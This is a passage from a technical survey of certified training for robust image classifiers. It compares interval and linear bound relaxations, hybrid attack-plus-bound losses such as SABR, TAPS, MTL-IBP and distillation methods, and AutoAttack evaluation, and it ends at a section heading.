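
IBP was best in five of the six combinations of dataset and network. The exception was a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), where CROWN-IBP reached 41.1% and IBP reached 40.4%.

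hBox is provably tighter than IBP on every network, so it can certify every image that IBP can. The best weights for hBox must therefore certify at least as many of a given set of images as the best weights for IBP. This argument doesn't cover generalisation to new images, so IBP's slack might still help as a regulariser. If we set that aside, hBox must train worse because gradient descent finds worse weights when it follows the tighter bound.

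### Jumps and steep curves in the loss

Jovanović and colleagues identified two properties of a bound that could mislead gradient descent. The first is discontinuity, where a tiny change in the weights can make the bound jump. For example, take the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + w)$ with $x$ between −1 and 1. When $w is slightly below zero, CROWN uses a lower line with slope 0, which gives a lower bound of 0 on the neuron's output. When $w$ is slightly above zero, it uses slope 1, and the lower bound drops to about −1. The gradient on either side does not reflect this jump. IBP's lower bound stays at 0, so CROWN's rule can make an individual bound looser than IBP's. In hBox, a similar jump occurs whenever a neuron changes from unstable to always on. IBP and COAP are continuous in the weights.

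The second property, sensitivity, is how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. Jovanović and colleagues shifted the first layer's weights by an amount $\delta$ along the gradient and derived the algebraic form of the output bounds. With IBP and hBox, these are piecewise linear in $\delta$. With COAP and CROWN, the slope $u/(u-l)$ is already a ratio of two quantities that depend on $\delta$, and every further layer combines many such ratios. For two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the bound is a ratio of polynomials whose degree can reach 60,000 with CROWN or COAP and 20,100 with CROWN-IBP. These are worst-case degrees, and most of the terms may be negligible in practice, but the researchers found that COAP's bound was highly nonlinear from early in training.

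Only IBP avoids both problems, which fits its results, but the five relaxations differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the cause. A more controlled experiment widened IBP's intervals before every ReLU. One version extended both ends by a constant $\omega$. Another extended them by an amount that repeatedly rose from 0 to $\omega$ and dropped back as the interval's end moved. This made the second version discontinuous, but its bounds were never looser than the first's. On MNIST with $\omega = 1$, the continuous version reached 80.0% certified accuracy. The discontinuous version reached 81.8% with one jump per unit, but only 57.0% with 1,000 jumps per unit. This is good evidence that jumps can hurt training more than tighter bounds help it, although the jumps may be far more frequent here than in ordinary CROWN training.

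They also tried to repair the existing relaxations by generating every sound combination of upper and lower lines from a set of candidates. Removing a jump generally loosened the bound or introduced a new jump elsewhere, and none of the modified relaxations beat IBP.

### How the loss changes during training

In *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples* (2021), Lee, Lee and colleagues studied the same puzzle by measuring how much the loss varied along the gradient direction during training. On CIFAR-10, they raised the radius from 0 to 8/255 between epochs 10 and 130. COAP and CROWN-IBP started with lower training losses than IBP (0.85 and 1.20, against 1.64) because their bounds were tighter. But their losses varied much more along the gradient, and successive gradients often pointed in different directions. Their best certified errors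 were 73.9% and 75.8%, compared with 73.2% for IBP.

IBP is itself a linear relaxation in which every line has slope zero, so the vector $g$ in its final bound $g \cdot x + h$ is always zero. Lee and colleagues proved an upper limit on how much the loss gradient can change between two updates. Two of the limit's three terms measure how $g$ varies with the weights, and both are zero for IBP. Jovanović and colleagues object that the theorem assumes a degree of smoothness that discontinuous relaxations such as CROWN-IBP lack. The measurements do not depend on the theorem, however.

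Zero slopes are not enough by themselves. When Lee and colleagues set the lower slopes of all unstable ReLUs in CROWN-IBP to zero, the loss became smoother but the bound looser, and the networks were worse. Their own method starts from random lower slopes and adjusts them with one gradient step that tightens the bound. This tends to push many slopes to zero, so the loss also gets smoother. Here are the certified errors for the smaller of their CIFAR-10 networks:

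| Radius | IBP | CROWN-IBP | COAP | Optimised slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 55.4% | 50.2% | 48.5% | 49.4% |
| 4/255 | 62.8% | 64.5% | 61.9% | 61.5% |
| 6/255 | 68.8% | 71.0% | 69.0% | 66.9% |
| 8/255 | 71.0% | 75.4% | 73.0% | 69.7% |
| 16/255 | 78.3% | 84.4% | 82.1% | 77.9% |

COAP beats IBP at the two smallest radii and loses to it at the three largest. The paradox therefore depends on the radius, and Jovanović and colleagues had tested only large radii.

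A common version of CROWN-IBP moves gradually from the linear bound to IBP's during training. Its developers originally argued that the tighter bound gives IBP a good starting point. Lee and colleagues argue instead that the IBP term makes the loss smoother. On a deeper CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, training with the linear bound throughout gave a certified error of 73.3%, while the schedule's developers reported 66.9% with the schedule. At 2/255, the schedule gave a higher error than the linear bound alone, 52.3% against 46.2%, as one would expect if tightness matters more when the radius is small.

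### Where tighter bounds train better

De Bartolomeis and colleagues found the same exception at small $\ell_\infty$ radii, where COAP gave the best certified training results on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. With $\ell_2$ perturbations, the usual order reversed completely. COAP, the tightest relaxation in their comparison, did best on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the two versions of IBP did worst. They measured robust error with a strong attack, so COAP's advantage doesn't come from evaluating each network with its own bound. But COAP required too much computation to run on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

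Network depth also appears to affect whether tighter bounds train worse. In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) certified all their networks with the same complete verifier. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, their smallest network reached 37.7% certified accuracy when trained with IBP and 36.7% with CROWN. On a deeper network, where interval widths compound over more layers, CROWN reached 53.2% and IBP 45.4%.

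### Smoothing the loss

If jumps and narrow local minima cause the trouble, then smoothing them away should bring back the advantage of tight bounds. Balauca and colleagues tested this by replacing the certified loss $L(\theta)$ with its average over random changes to the weights,

$$L_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta' \sim \mathcal{N}(\theta,\, \sigma^2 I)}\, L(\theta').$$

They proved that this average is continuous and infinitely differentiable even where $L$ jumps, provided $L$ does not grow too fast. Averaging also makes local minima shallower, so there must be enough noise to remove the bad minima without flattening the useful ones.

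Two methods were used to estimate the gradient of the smoothed loss. PGPE (policy gradients with parameter-based exploration) measures the loss with random noise added to the weights, then with the same noise subtracted, and compares the two. Repeating this with different noise shows which directions lower the loss. PGPE needs no backpropagation, so it works even for bounds that have no usable gradient, but it takes many samples. RGS (randomised gradient smoothing) averages ordinary gradients at a few perturbed weight settings. It is up to 40 times faster than PGPE, but it is only an approximation because the averaged gradients don't account for jumps in the loss.

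On a small MNIST network at radius 0.1, both methods reversed the order of the relaxations:

| Bound used in training | Ordinary gradient | PGPE | RGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 91.2% | 87.0% | 90.5% |
| CROWN-IBP | 88.8% | 90.2% | 90.7% |
| CROWN | 90.0% | 91.5% | 91.9% |

Part of the reversal comes from IBP getting worse, and the best smoothed result is only 0.7 points above ordinary IBP training. The effect was much larger on an even smaller network with about 1,100 weights, where PGPE raised CROWN's certified accuracy from 68.5% to 85.0%, compared with 82.5% for ordinary IBP. A tighter version of CROWN, which optimises the lower slopes, reached 85.2%.

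Smoothing helped less on the deeper CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, where RGS raised CROWN from 53.2% to 54.9%. CROWN already had most of its lead over IBP there without smoothing. A wider version of the network, with 1.25 million weights, reached 59.3% with CROWN and RGS, while IBP reached 56.0% on a seven-layer network with 17.2 million weights.

At 8/255, smoothing did not restore the advantage of tighter bounds. Training the deeper network with CROWN and RGS gave 25.3% certified accuracy, against 29.1% for IBP. Continuing from the IBP-trained weights with CROWN and RGS gave 29.3%. Balauca and colleagues suspect that large radii make so many neurons unstable that a network needs stronger regularisation than CROWN provides. If so, IBP's looseness helps at large radii for reasons unrelated to optimisation, which agrees with the finding that tighter networks certified more images at those radii.

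Computation also limits the approach. PGPE took about 300 GPU-hours to train one small MNIST network. RGS only doubles the time of ordinary CROWN training, but CROWN training required too much computation for the seven-layer networks on which IBP-based methods get their best results.

### What interval bounds can represent

Baader and colleagues proved in 2020 that, for any continuous function, there are ReLU networks that approximate it as closely as desired and whose IBP output bounds are also as close as desired to the function's true range. This theorem, which Jovanović and colleagues cite, largely rules out the possibility that networks with tight interval bounds are unable to represent good classifiers.

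Tighter relaxations don't always give exact bounds. For example, a network can compute the maximum of two inputs between 0 and 1 as $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. The largest possible output is 1, but the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5 and IBP gives 2. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2024), Baader, Müller and colleagues proved that no ReLU network that computes this function makes the triangle relaxation exact on every box of inputs. They also found that tighter relaxations can exactly analyze more functions of a single input than IBP can.

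Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2022), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, proved that for any network classifying just three points, there is a true robustness statement about those points that interval analysis cannot prove. This is compatible with the approximation theorem because that theorem lets us choose the network after fixing the desired accuracy, whereas here the network is fixed before we choose a statement on which IBP fails. A classifier needs only positive margins, not exact bounds, so neither impossibility result sets an upper limit on certified accuracy for a given dataset and radius. The approximation theorem also doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find the networks it describes.

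## Losses that combine an attack and a bound

At small radii, IBP training tightens the bounds more than necessary and lowers both clean and certified accuracy. Several methods therefore reduce the influence of the bound by combining it with an attack. The resulting loss is usually unsound, meaning it can be lower than the worst-case loss.

### Why the training loss need not be an upper bound

A separate verifier produces the certificate after training, and its proof depends only on the finished weights. A poorly chosen training loss may leave few images that the verifier can certify, but every certificate it issues is still valid.

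For example, the small network at $c = 2.5$ has an IBP lower bound of −1.1 on its margin, so certified training would keep changing the weights. But a verifier could treat each on-off pattern of the two ReLUs as a separate case. The sum of their outputs is at most 1.6 when both are on, 1.8 when one is on and 0 when neither is, so the margin never falls below 0.7 and the network is already provably robust. Training only has to make the bounds tight enough for the verifier to finish in time.

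Dividing an unsound training loss by $\ln 2$ no longer gives an upper bound on robust error, even on the training images. The loss is also unreliable for choosing which version of the weights to keep. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, call it impractical to select weights directly by such a loss and instead average the weights over part of training.

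### Attacks inside a relaxation

COLT, which Balunović and Vechev introduced in 2020, runs the attack on a hidden layer instead of on the image. Split the network into a first part $h$ and a second part $g$, and let $R(x)$ be a relaxation that contains every output of $h$ the attacker can produce. PGD then searches $R(x)$ for a point where the loss is high, and training adjusts $g$ to lower the loss there:

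$$\min_{g}\; \max_{z \in R(x)} L(g(z), y).$$

COLT trains the network layer by layer, freezing the layers before the split. The exact maximum of the loss over $R(x)$ is at least the worst-case loss, because $R(x)$ includes all the reachable points. PGD may miss that maximum, so the loss it finds can be above or below the worst-case loss.

If we split the small network after its two ReLUs and use the triangle relaxation, only a linear layer remains, so the attack has no flat regions to get stuck in. It reaches the largest sum the relaxation allows, 2.7, and returns a margin of $c - 2.7$. An ordinary attack started at the clean point would return $c$.

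*Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) groups COLT with other methods that add some verifiability to adversarial training. With strong verifiers, these methods beat pure certified training at small radii but did worse in other settings.

### Adding a bound to the adversarial loss

Fan and Li (2021) minimised the sum of the adversarial and IBP losses with a specialised optimiser. After a successful attack on the small network at $c = 2.5$, the sum is $0.403 + 1.387 = 1.790$. Although the two losses are weighted equally, the IBP loss supplies 82% of the combined gradient on the two output weights.

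IBP-R (2022) adds a different penalty to the adversarial loss. For each unstable ReLU with input limits $l < 0 < u$, the penalty is proportional to $u\,|l|$, which is twice the area of the triangle around that ReLU. In the small network, the two products sum to $2 \times 1.8 \times 2.2 = 7.92$. The penalty is zero once every ReLU is stable, but it applies the same formula to all unstable neurons, including those that don't affect the margins.

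### A small box around the attacked point

SABR, which Müller and colleagues proposed in 2023, computes IBP bounds over only a small part of the perturbation set. A coefficient $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 sets the size of that part:

1. Run an attack to find $x_{\text{adv}}$.
2. Move $x_{\text{adv}}$ inwards, if necessary, until no coordinate is more than $(1-\lambda)\varepsilon$ from the clean image. Call the result $x_\lambda$.
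3. Run IBP on the box of radius $\lambda\varepsilon$ around $x_\lambda$ and compute the cross-entropy from the resulting margin bounds.

Step 2 keeps the box inside the original perturbation set. At $\lambda = 0$, the box is a single point and the loss is the adversarial loss. At $\lambda = 1$, the box is the whole perturbation set and the loss is the ordinary IBP loss.

In the small network, take the attacked corner $(0.8, 1)$ and $\lambda = 0.1$. The box is centred at $(0.7, 0.9)$ with radius 0.1. The first ReLU's input then lies between 1.4 and 1.8, and the second's between −0.4 and 0. The second ReLU stays off, so IBP gives a margin of 0.7, which is the true worst margin. The bound only starts to loosen when $\lambda$ exceeds 0.1:

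| λ | Margin bound | SABR loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.403 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.744 |
| 1 | −1.1 | 1.387 |

SABR depends on the attack finding the right region. If the attack stays at the clean point, a box with $\lambda = 0.1$ covers only points where both ReLUs are off. The loss is then 0.079, and its gradient with respect to the output weights is zero, as in adversarial training.

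### IBP for the first layers and PGD for the rest

TAPS, published by Mao and colleagues in 2023, also splits the network in two. IBP computes a box $B(x)$ that contains every output of the first part. PGD then attacks the second part within that box, once for each wrong class $j$, and returns a point $z^j$ where the margin over that class is low. The loss is

$$\ln\Big(1 + \sum_{j\ne y} e^{-m_j(z^j)}\Big),$$

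where $m_j(z^j)$ is the margin that the second part computes at that point.

The box includes points the attacker can't reach, while PGD underestimates the worst loss inside the box, so the two errors partly cancel. Unlike COLT, TAPS trains both parts of the network at the same time, so it has to pass the gradient from the attacked point back to the box. For example, if a coordinate of $z^j$ lies at the top of its interval, its gradient goes to that upper limit, and from there to the weights of the first part.

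The separate attacks make TAPS slow. Melis and colleagues list its time per batch as $2t + K(M+1)(T-t)$, where $T$ is the time for ordinary training, $t$ is the portion of $T$ spent on the first part, $K$ is the number of classes and $M$ is the number of attack steps. SABR takes $(M+2)T$. With ten classes, eight attack steps and 80% of the computation in the first part, TAPS takes $19.6T$ and SABR takes $10T$. A variant called STAPS starts TAPS from SABR's small box instead of the whole perturbation set.

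### Expressive losses

All these methods try to get close to the worst-case loss by combining a lower and an upper estimate. De Palma and colleagues proposed that what matters most is being able to adjust the balance between the two. They call a family of losses $L_\alpha$ expressive if it meets these conditions for every input:

- $L_0$ is the adversarial loss and $L_1$ is the certified loss.
- $L_\alpha$ always lies between those two.
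- $L_\alpha$ is continuous in $\alpha$ and rises as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1.

SABR is expressive with $\alpha = \lambda$, but Fan and Li's plain sum is not, because it has no coefficient to adjust. To test whether expressivity was enough by itself, De Palma and colleagues built three very simple expressive losses. Below, $L_{\text{adv}}$ and $L_{\text{cert}}$ are the adversarial and certified losses, and $\underline{m}_j$ is the IBP bound on margin $j$.

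MTL-IBP (for "multi-task learning") averages the losses:

$$L_{\text{MTL}} = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{adv}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{cert}}.$$

CC-IBP (for "convex combination") averages the margins and then computes one cross-entropy:

$$L_{\text{CC}} = \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{-[(1-\alpha)\,m_j(x_{\text{adv}}) + \alpha\,\underline{m}_j]}\Big).$$

Exp-IBP averages the logarithms of the losses, which amounts to multiplying powers of them:

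$$L_{\text{Exp}} = L_{\text{adv}}^{\,1-\alpha}\; L_{\text{cert}}^{\,\alpha}.$$

With careful tuning, all three matched or exceeded the best published results of the time. Tuned expressive losses improved on those results considerably on the two larger datasets, TinyImageNet and a reduced version of ImageNet. De Palma and colleagues conclude that expressivity matters more than the particular formula. They also found that a closer approximation to the worst-case loss did not necessarily give a better network, contrary to the reasoning behind SABR and TAPS.

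In the small network, the adversarial loss already equals the worst-case loss when the attack succeeds, so MTL-IBP matches it at $\alpha = 0$. If the attack gets stuck at the clean point, MTL-IBP needs $\alpha \approx 0.25$ to match the worst-case loss. This suggests one difficulty with aiming for that loss, since no single coefficient is right for both cases, let alone for every image in a dataset.

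### The same α in four losses

Here are the losses for the small network at $c = 2.5$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, and their gradients with respect to the second ReLU's output weight $w_2$. The successful attack returns the corner $(0.8, 1)$, where the second ReLU is off.

| Loss | Value, attack succeeds | Gradient on $w_2$ | Value, attack stuck | Gradient on $w_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.403 | 0 | 0.079 | 0 |
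| SABR | 0.403 | 0 | 0.079 | 0 |
| Exp-IBP | 0.456 | 0.044 | 0.105 | 0.010 |
| CC-IBP | 0.467 | 0.067 | 0.111 | 0.019 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.502 | 0.135 | 0.210 | 0.135 |
| Certified (IBP) | 1.387 | 1.350 | 1.387 | 1.350 |

MTL-IBP, CC-IBP and Exp-IBP average at different stages. CC-IBP averages the margins 0.7 and −1.1 to get 0.52, then computes the loss. MTL-IBP computes both losses, then averages them. Cross-entropy is convex in the margin, so the loss at an average margin is never higher than the average of the losses, and the CC-IBP loss is never above the MTL-IBP loss at the same $\alpha$. Exp-IBP takes the geometric mean of the two losses, which cannot exceed their arithmetic mean, so its loss is never above that of MTL-IBP either. With two classes, as here, the CC-IBP loss always lies between the other two.

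The losses' gradients differ more than their values. MTL-IBP always weights the certified loss's gradient by $\alpha$. CC-IBP gives it less weight here because the probability of the wrong class is 0.37 at the averaged margin and 0.75 at the IBP bound. Exp-IBP multiplies the gradient by $\alpha L_{\text{Exp}}/L_{\text{cert}}$, which is 0.033. With the same $\alpha$, the bound's effect on $w_2$ is three times as strong in MTL-IBP as in Exp-IBP.

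The gap widens when the bounds are very loose. Suppose the attack finds a margin of 0.7 but the IBP bound is −100, so the certified loss is 100. At $\alpha = 0.1$, MTL-IBP gives 10.4, CC-IBP 9.4 and Exp-IBP only 0.70. Exp-IBP keeps a very large certified loss from dominating the adversarial loss. A drawback of multiplying the two losses is that the whole loss is close to zero if the attack fails so badly that the adversarial loss is close to zero.

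### Choosing α

The coefficient $\alpha$ controls how much training tightens the bounds. Even a complete verifier can prove little about the network if $\alpha$ is very small. Raising $\alpha$ to near 1 may make a fast incomplete verifier sufficient, but it lowers clean accuracy. The best $\alpha$ is therefore larger for less precise verifiers.

Melis and colleagues varied the coefficient of their method from 0.0005 to 0.05 on TinyImageNet at radius 1/255. As the coefficient decreased, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose steadily. Certified accuracy rose at first, then fell sharply once the bounds became too loose for the verifier.

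In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma used the following values for a seven-layer convolutional network:

| Dataset and radius | CC-IBP | MTL-IBP | SABR |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.01 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The coefficient for CC-IBP is 50 times as large at 8/255 as at 2/255, which fits the earlier evidence that large radii need tight bounds. MTL-IBP has the lowest value at both small radii, as its stronger gradient would suggest. Small changes in tuning can matter a good deal. On TinyImageNet, De Palma improved both the clean and certified accuracy of CC-IBP by lowering $\alpha$ from the originally published 0.01 to 0.003. He tuned on the evaluation images, as is usual in this literature, so the reported accuracies are probably a little optimistic.

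In most of De Palma's experiments, the attack was a single step of length $10\varepsilon$ from a random start, so after clipping, every pixel with a nonzero gradient ends at the edge of its range. A step of $2\varepsilon$ was long enough to cause collapse in Wong and colleagues' adversarial training, but here the bound term also constrains the network. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, De Palma's attack took eight steps in a ball of radius $2.1\varepsilon$. As with N-FGSM, the attacked point can then lie outside the original ball, so even $\alpha = 0$ does not guarantee a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

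### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Adversarially trained networks have better clean accuracy than certified ones, although verifiers can prove little about them. Knowledge distillation, which trains one network (the student) to imitate another (the teacher), can transfer some of that accuracy. De Palma used it in a method called CC-Dist, where the teacher is adversarially trained and has the same architecture as the student.

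The student imitates the teacher's features, the outputs of its last hidden layer. Let $h^t(x)$ be the teacher's features for the clean image and $h(x')$ the student's for a perturbed one. Ideally, training would minimise the largest squared distance between them over the perturbation set, which is as hard to compute as the worst-case loss. CC-Dist replaces it with an approximation based on the same averaging as in CC-IBP. If IBP gives the limits $\underline{h}$ and $\overline{h}$ for the student's features, the averaged limits are

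$$\underline{h}^\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,h(x_{\text{adv}}) + \alpha\,\underline{h}, \qquad \overline{h}^\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,h(x_{\text{adv}}) + \alpha\,\overline{h}.$$

The squared distance from a fixed number to a point in an interval is largest at one of the interval's ends. The distillation term therefore checks both ends for each feature $i$:

$$R_\alpha = \sum_i \max\Big\{\big(\underline{h}^\alpha_i - h^t_i(x)\big)^2,\; \big(\overline{h}^\alpha_i - h^t_i(x)\big)^2\Big\}.$$

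At $\alpha = 0$ this is the distance at the attacked point, which is a lower bound on the largest distance. At $\alpha = 1$ it is an upper bound. The full loss is

$$L_{\text{CC-Dist}} = L_{\text{CC}} + \beta R_\alpha, \qquad \beta = \frac{5}{w},$$

where $w$ is the number of features. The last layer is linear, so computing margin bounds from the averaged feature limits gives exactly the averaged margins of CC-IBP. Both parts of the loss thus act on the same intervals.

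De Palma trained each network six times with and without the distillation term. These are the mean accuracies:

| Dataset and radius | Clean, CC-IBP | Clean, CC-Dist | Certified, CC-IBP | Certified, CC-Dist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83% | 81.59% | 63.51% | 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13% | 55.18% | 34.89% | 35.05% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31% | 43.86% | 26.45% | 27.61% |
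| Reduced ImageNet, 1/255 | 26.41% | 28.62% | 13.56% | 14.12% |

Among these gains, the 95% confidence intervals overlap only for certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The comparison slightly favours CC-Dist, because De Palma tried several teachers and kept those that gave the best students. But distillation also raised the mean certified accuracy of SABR, MTL-IBP and IBP-R on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 by 0.8 to 0.9 points, although only the gain for MTL-IBP exceeded the variation between runs.

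The teacher has to be robust, since teachers trained without attacks gave worse results. But a more accurate teacher does not always produce a better student. On TinyImageNet, a teacher with a different architecture had 50.90% clean accuracy against the usual teacher's 47.18%, but its student was worse on both measures. That teacher was trained for only 30 epochs, compared with 100 for the usual one, so the experiment does not rule out gains from stronger teachers.

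Including the teacher's training, CC-Dist took about 17% longer to train than CC-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and almost 70% longer on TinyImageNet. Verification also took about 55% longer in the CIFAR-10 setting.

### Imitating the teacher's probabilities

AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, imitates the teacher's class probabilities instead of its features. Let $q_i$ be the probability that the teacher gives to class $i$ on the clean image, and $p_i$ the student's probability at the attacked point. The loss is

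$$L_{\text{AD-CERT}} = (1-\alpha)\sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{p_i} + \alpha\,L_{\text{cert}}.$$

AD-CERT replaces the adversarial loss in MTL-IBP with a distillation term. The gradient of this term with respect to the student's logit for class $i$ is $p_i - q_i$, where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities for that class. The gradient in ordinary adversarial training has the same form, with $q_i$ equal to 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The distillation term therefore amounts to adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities as labels.

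Those softer labels give the student a finite target margin, whereas cross-entropy with hard labels keeps falling as the margin grows. The distillation term is lowest when the margin between classes $i$ and $j$ equals $\ln(q_i/q_j)$, where $q$ is the teacher's predicted probability. With two classes and a teacher that is 90% confident in the true class, the target is $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. At the small network's worst corner, where the margin is 0.7, the student gives the true class a probability of 0.67. The gradient pushing the margin up is then 0.23, compared with 0.33 for a hard label.

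The distillation term can exceed the worst-case loss. If the student is 99.9% confident at its worst point and the teacher is 90% confident, the worst-case loss is 0.001 but the distillation term is 0.37. AD-CERT is therefore not an expressive loss under the formal definition. Melis and colleagues argue that the term can still fill the role of a lower bound during training.

AD-CERT reaches 65.08% certified and 79.21% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, compared with the 64.41% and 78.82% that *CTBENCH* reports for MTL-IBP. Its certified accuracy is 35.84% at 8/255 and 28.19% on TinyImageNet. On CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, these results are on average 0.37 points above the best earlier certified accuracies for ReLU networks. The experiment was repeated with different random seeds only at 8/255, where the mean over three runs was 35.78% for AD-CERT and 35.05% for MTL-IBP. The gain at 2/255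 is small enough that repeated runs would be useful there too. A second table in the AD-CERT paper gives 65.20% rather than 65.08% for what appears to be the same setting.

It remains unsettled whether it is better to imitate probabilities or features. Melis and colleagues trained CC-Dist in their own software with the same teachers as AD-CERT. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CC-Dist reached 59.80% certified accuracy, 5.4 points below AD-CERT. But that result is 4.6 points below the mean De Palma reported for CC-Dist, and their TinyImageNet result for CC-Dist is about 4 points below his. They acknowledge that further tuning of CC-Dist and its teacher could narrow the gap. When they tested four different teachers, the choice of teacher had little effect on certified accuracy, but they ran this test only at 8/255.

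De Palma had found the opposite, with 63.65% certified accuracy at 2/255 from imitating the teacher's logits and 64.60% from imitating its features. His version applied the imitation to the averaged margins of CC-IBP, which already include the bound, while AD-CERT applies it only at the attacked point and leaves the bound in a separate term. The two comparisons may disagree because of this difference rather than because one kind of output is better to imitate.

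Imitating the teacher on clean images alone does not transfer its robustness. Melis and colleagues removed the certified term from the loss and trained on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The teacher had 72.41% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. A student that matched the teacher's probabilities only on clean images had 30.72%, and one that matched them at attacked points had 73.62%. In CC-Dist, the CC-IBP part of the loss already trains the student at attacked points, and matching the teacher's features on clean images gave 64.50% certified accuracy at 2/255, close to the 64.60% from the full distillation term.

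### A bound term against catastrophic overfitting

A certified loss can also help when the goal is robustness to attacks rather than a certificate. One-step adversarial training is prone to catastrophic overfitting, in which the network becomes vulnerable to multi-step attacks while its one-step adversarial loss stays low. The IBP loss stays high, so including a fraction of it in the training loss still penalizes this vulnerability.

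When the attack on the small network gets stuck, MTL-IBP, CC-IBP and Exp-IBP still give a gradient on the output weights, because their bound includes the corners that the attack missed. SABR with a small box gives these weights no gradient, because its bound is tight but covers the wrong part of the perturbation set. Including a little of the bound over the whole set can therefore help when the attack gets stuck.

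De Palma and colleagues tested this idea with Exp-IBP in their study of one-step training. They tuned $\alpha$ for accuracy under attack, whereas earlier work had tuned it for certified accuracy. Exp-IBP prevented catastrophic overfitting in settings common in the literature on one-step training. In some of these settings, it matched or exceeded adversarial training with 5-step PGD, although its attack took only one step. The networks were also much easier to verify.

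Exp-IBP matched 5-step PGD in only some of those settings, and it did better relative to PGD on shallower networks and with longer training. By Melis and colleagues' formula for losses of this kind, a one-step attack with an IBP bound takes about $3T$ per batch and 5-step PGD takes $6T$, so doubling the number of epochs would eliminate the one-step attack's advantage.

To reduce computation, De Palma and colleagues replaced the IBP loss with a simpler penalty called ForwAbs, which takes only one additional evaluation of the network. Adding ForwAbs to one-step training also prevented catastrophic overfitting and improved robustness, with much less overhead than the expressive losses. ForwAbs only approximates the effect of the IBP loss and provides no guarantees about the network, but guarantees are unnecessary for a penalty meant only to stabilise training.

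## What each method guarantees at test time

Neither adversarial training nor certified training guarantees anything about a new input. Both minimise a loss on the training images, and even a low certified loss on those images doesn't rule out vulnerability on others. A guarantee requires running a verifier on the finished network and the new input. The verifier uses only the weights and the input, so in principle it could certify an adversarially trained network too. In practice it usually runs out of time on such networks, so the main evidence that they are robust comes from attack tests.

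A failed attack shows only that one search, with a given set of starting points and number of steps, found no misclassified point. How strongly this supports robustness depends on the quality of the attack.

### AutoAttack

Researchers who propose a defence usually choose the attacks that test it, and a badly tuned attack can make a defence look more robust than it is. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combines four attacks into AutoAttack, a standard test that needs no tuning. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

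| Attack | How it searches | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| APGD on cross-entropy | PGD with an automatic step size | One run of 100 steps |
| Targeted APGD on the DLR loss | The same, aimed at one wrong class at a time | 9 target classes, 100 steps each |
| Targeted FAB | Looks for the smallest change that produces a given wrong class | 9 target classes, 100 steps each |
| Square Attack | Random search using only the network's outputs | 5,000 queries |

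Ordinary PGD keeps the same step size throughout. APGD starts with a step of $2\varepsilon$ and halves it when progress stalls. In a run of 100 steps, it checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last check and that check did not halve the step size. After each halving, the search continues from the best point so far.

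The DLR loss (for "difference of logits ratio") deals with networks whose logits are so large that the gradient of cross-entropy rounds to zero. If $f_{(1)} \ge f_{(2)} \ge f_{(3)}$ are the three highest logits, it is

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\,\frac{f_y(x) - \max_{j\neq y} f_j(x)}{f_{(1)}(x) - f_{(3)}(x)}.$$

The numerator is the smallest margin, so the loss is positive exactly when the network is wrong. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the loss doesn't change. For logits of 5, 3 and 1, with the first class correct, the loss is −0.5 before and after scaling. The targeted version has a slightly different denominator and is applied to one wrong class at a time, which can also find mistakes that maximizing cross-entropy would miss.

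When Croce and Hein attacked 43 models trained for $\ell_\infty$ robustness, the choice of loss mattered more than the step size. The best general setting of PGD left an average accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.47% with the DLR loss. Replacing PGD with APGD, which adapts the step size, lowered these figures only to 54.00% and 48.53%.

Square Attack uses random search, which helps when gradients are uninformative. In the small network, both ReLUs are off around the clean point, so a gradient attack that starts there never moves. But two of the square's four corners attain the worst margin, and even guessing corners at random would soon find one.

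Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it found a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. They recommend it as the minimum test for a new defence. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the public leaderboard RobustBench covered more than 120 defended models. It listed each model's accuracy under AutoAttack beside the lowest accuracy found by any known attack, since another attack may have reduced accuracy further.

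### Adaptive attacks and the record of broken defences

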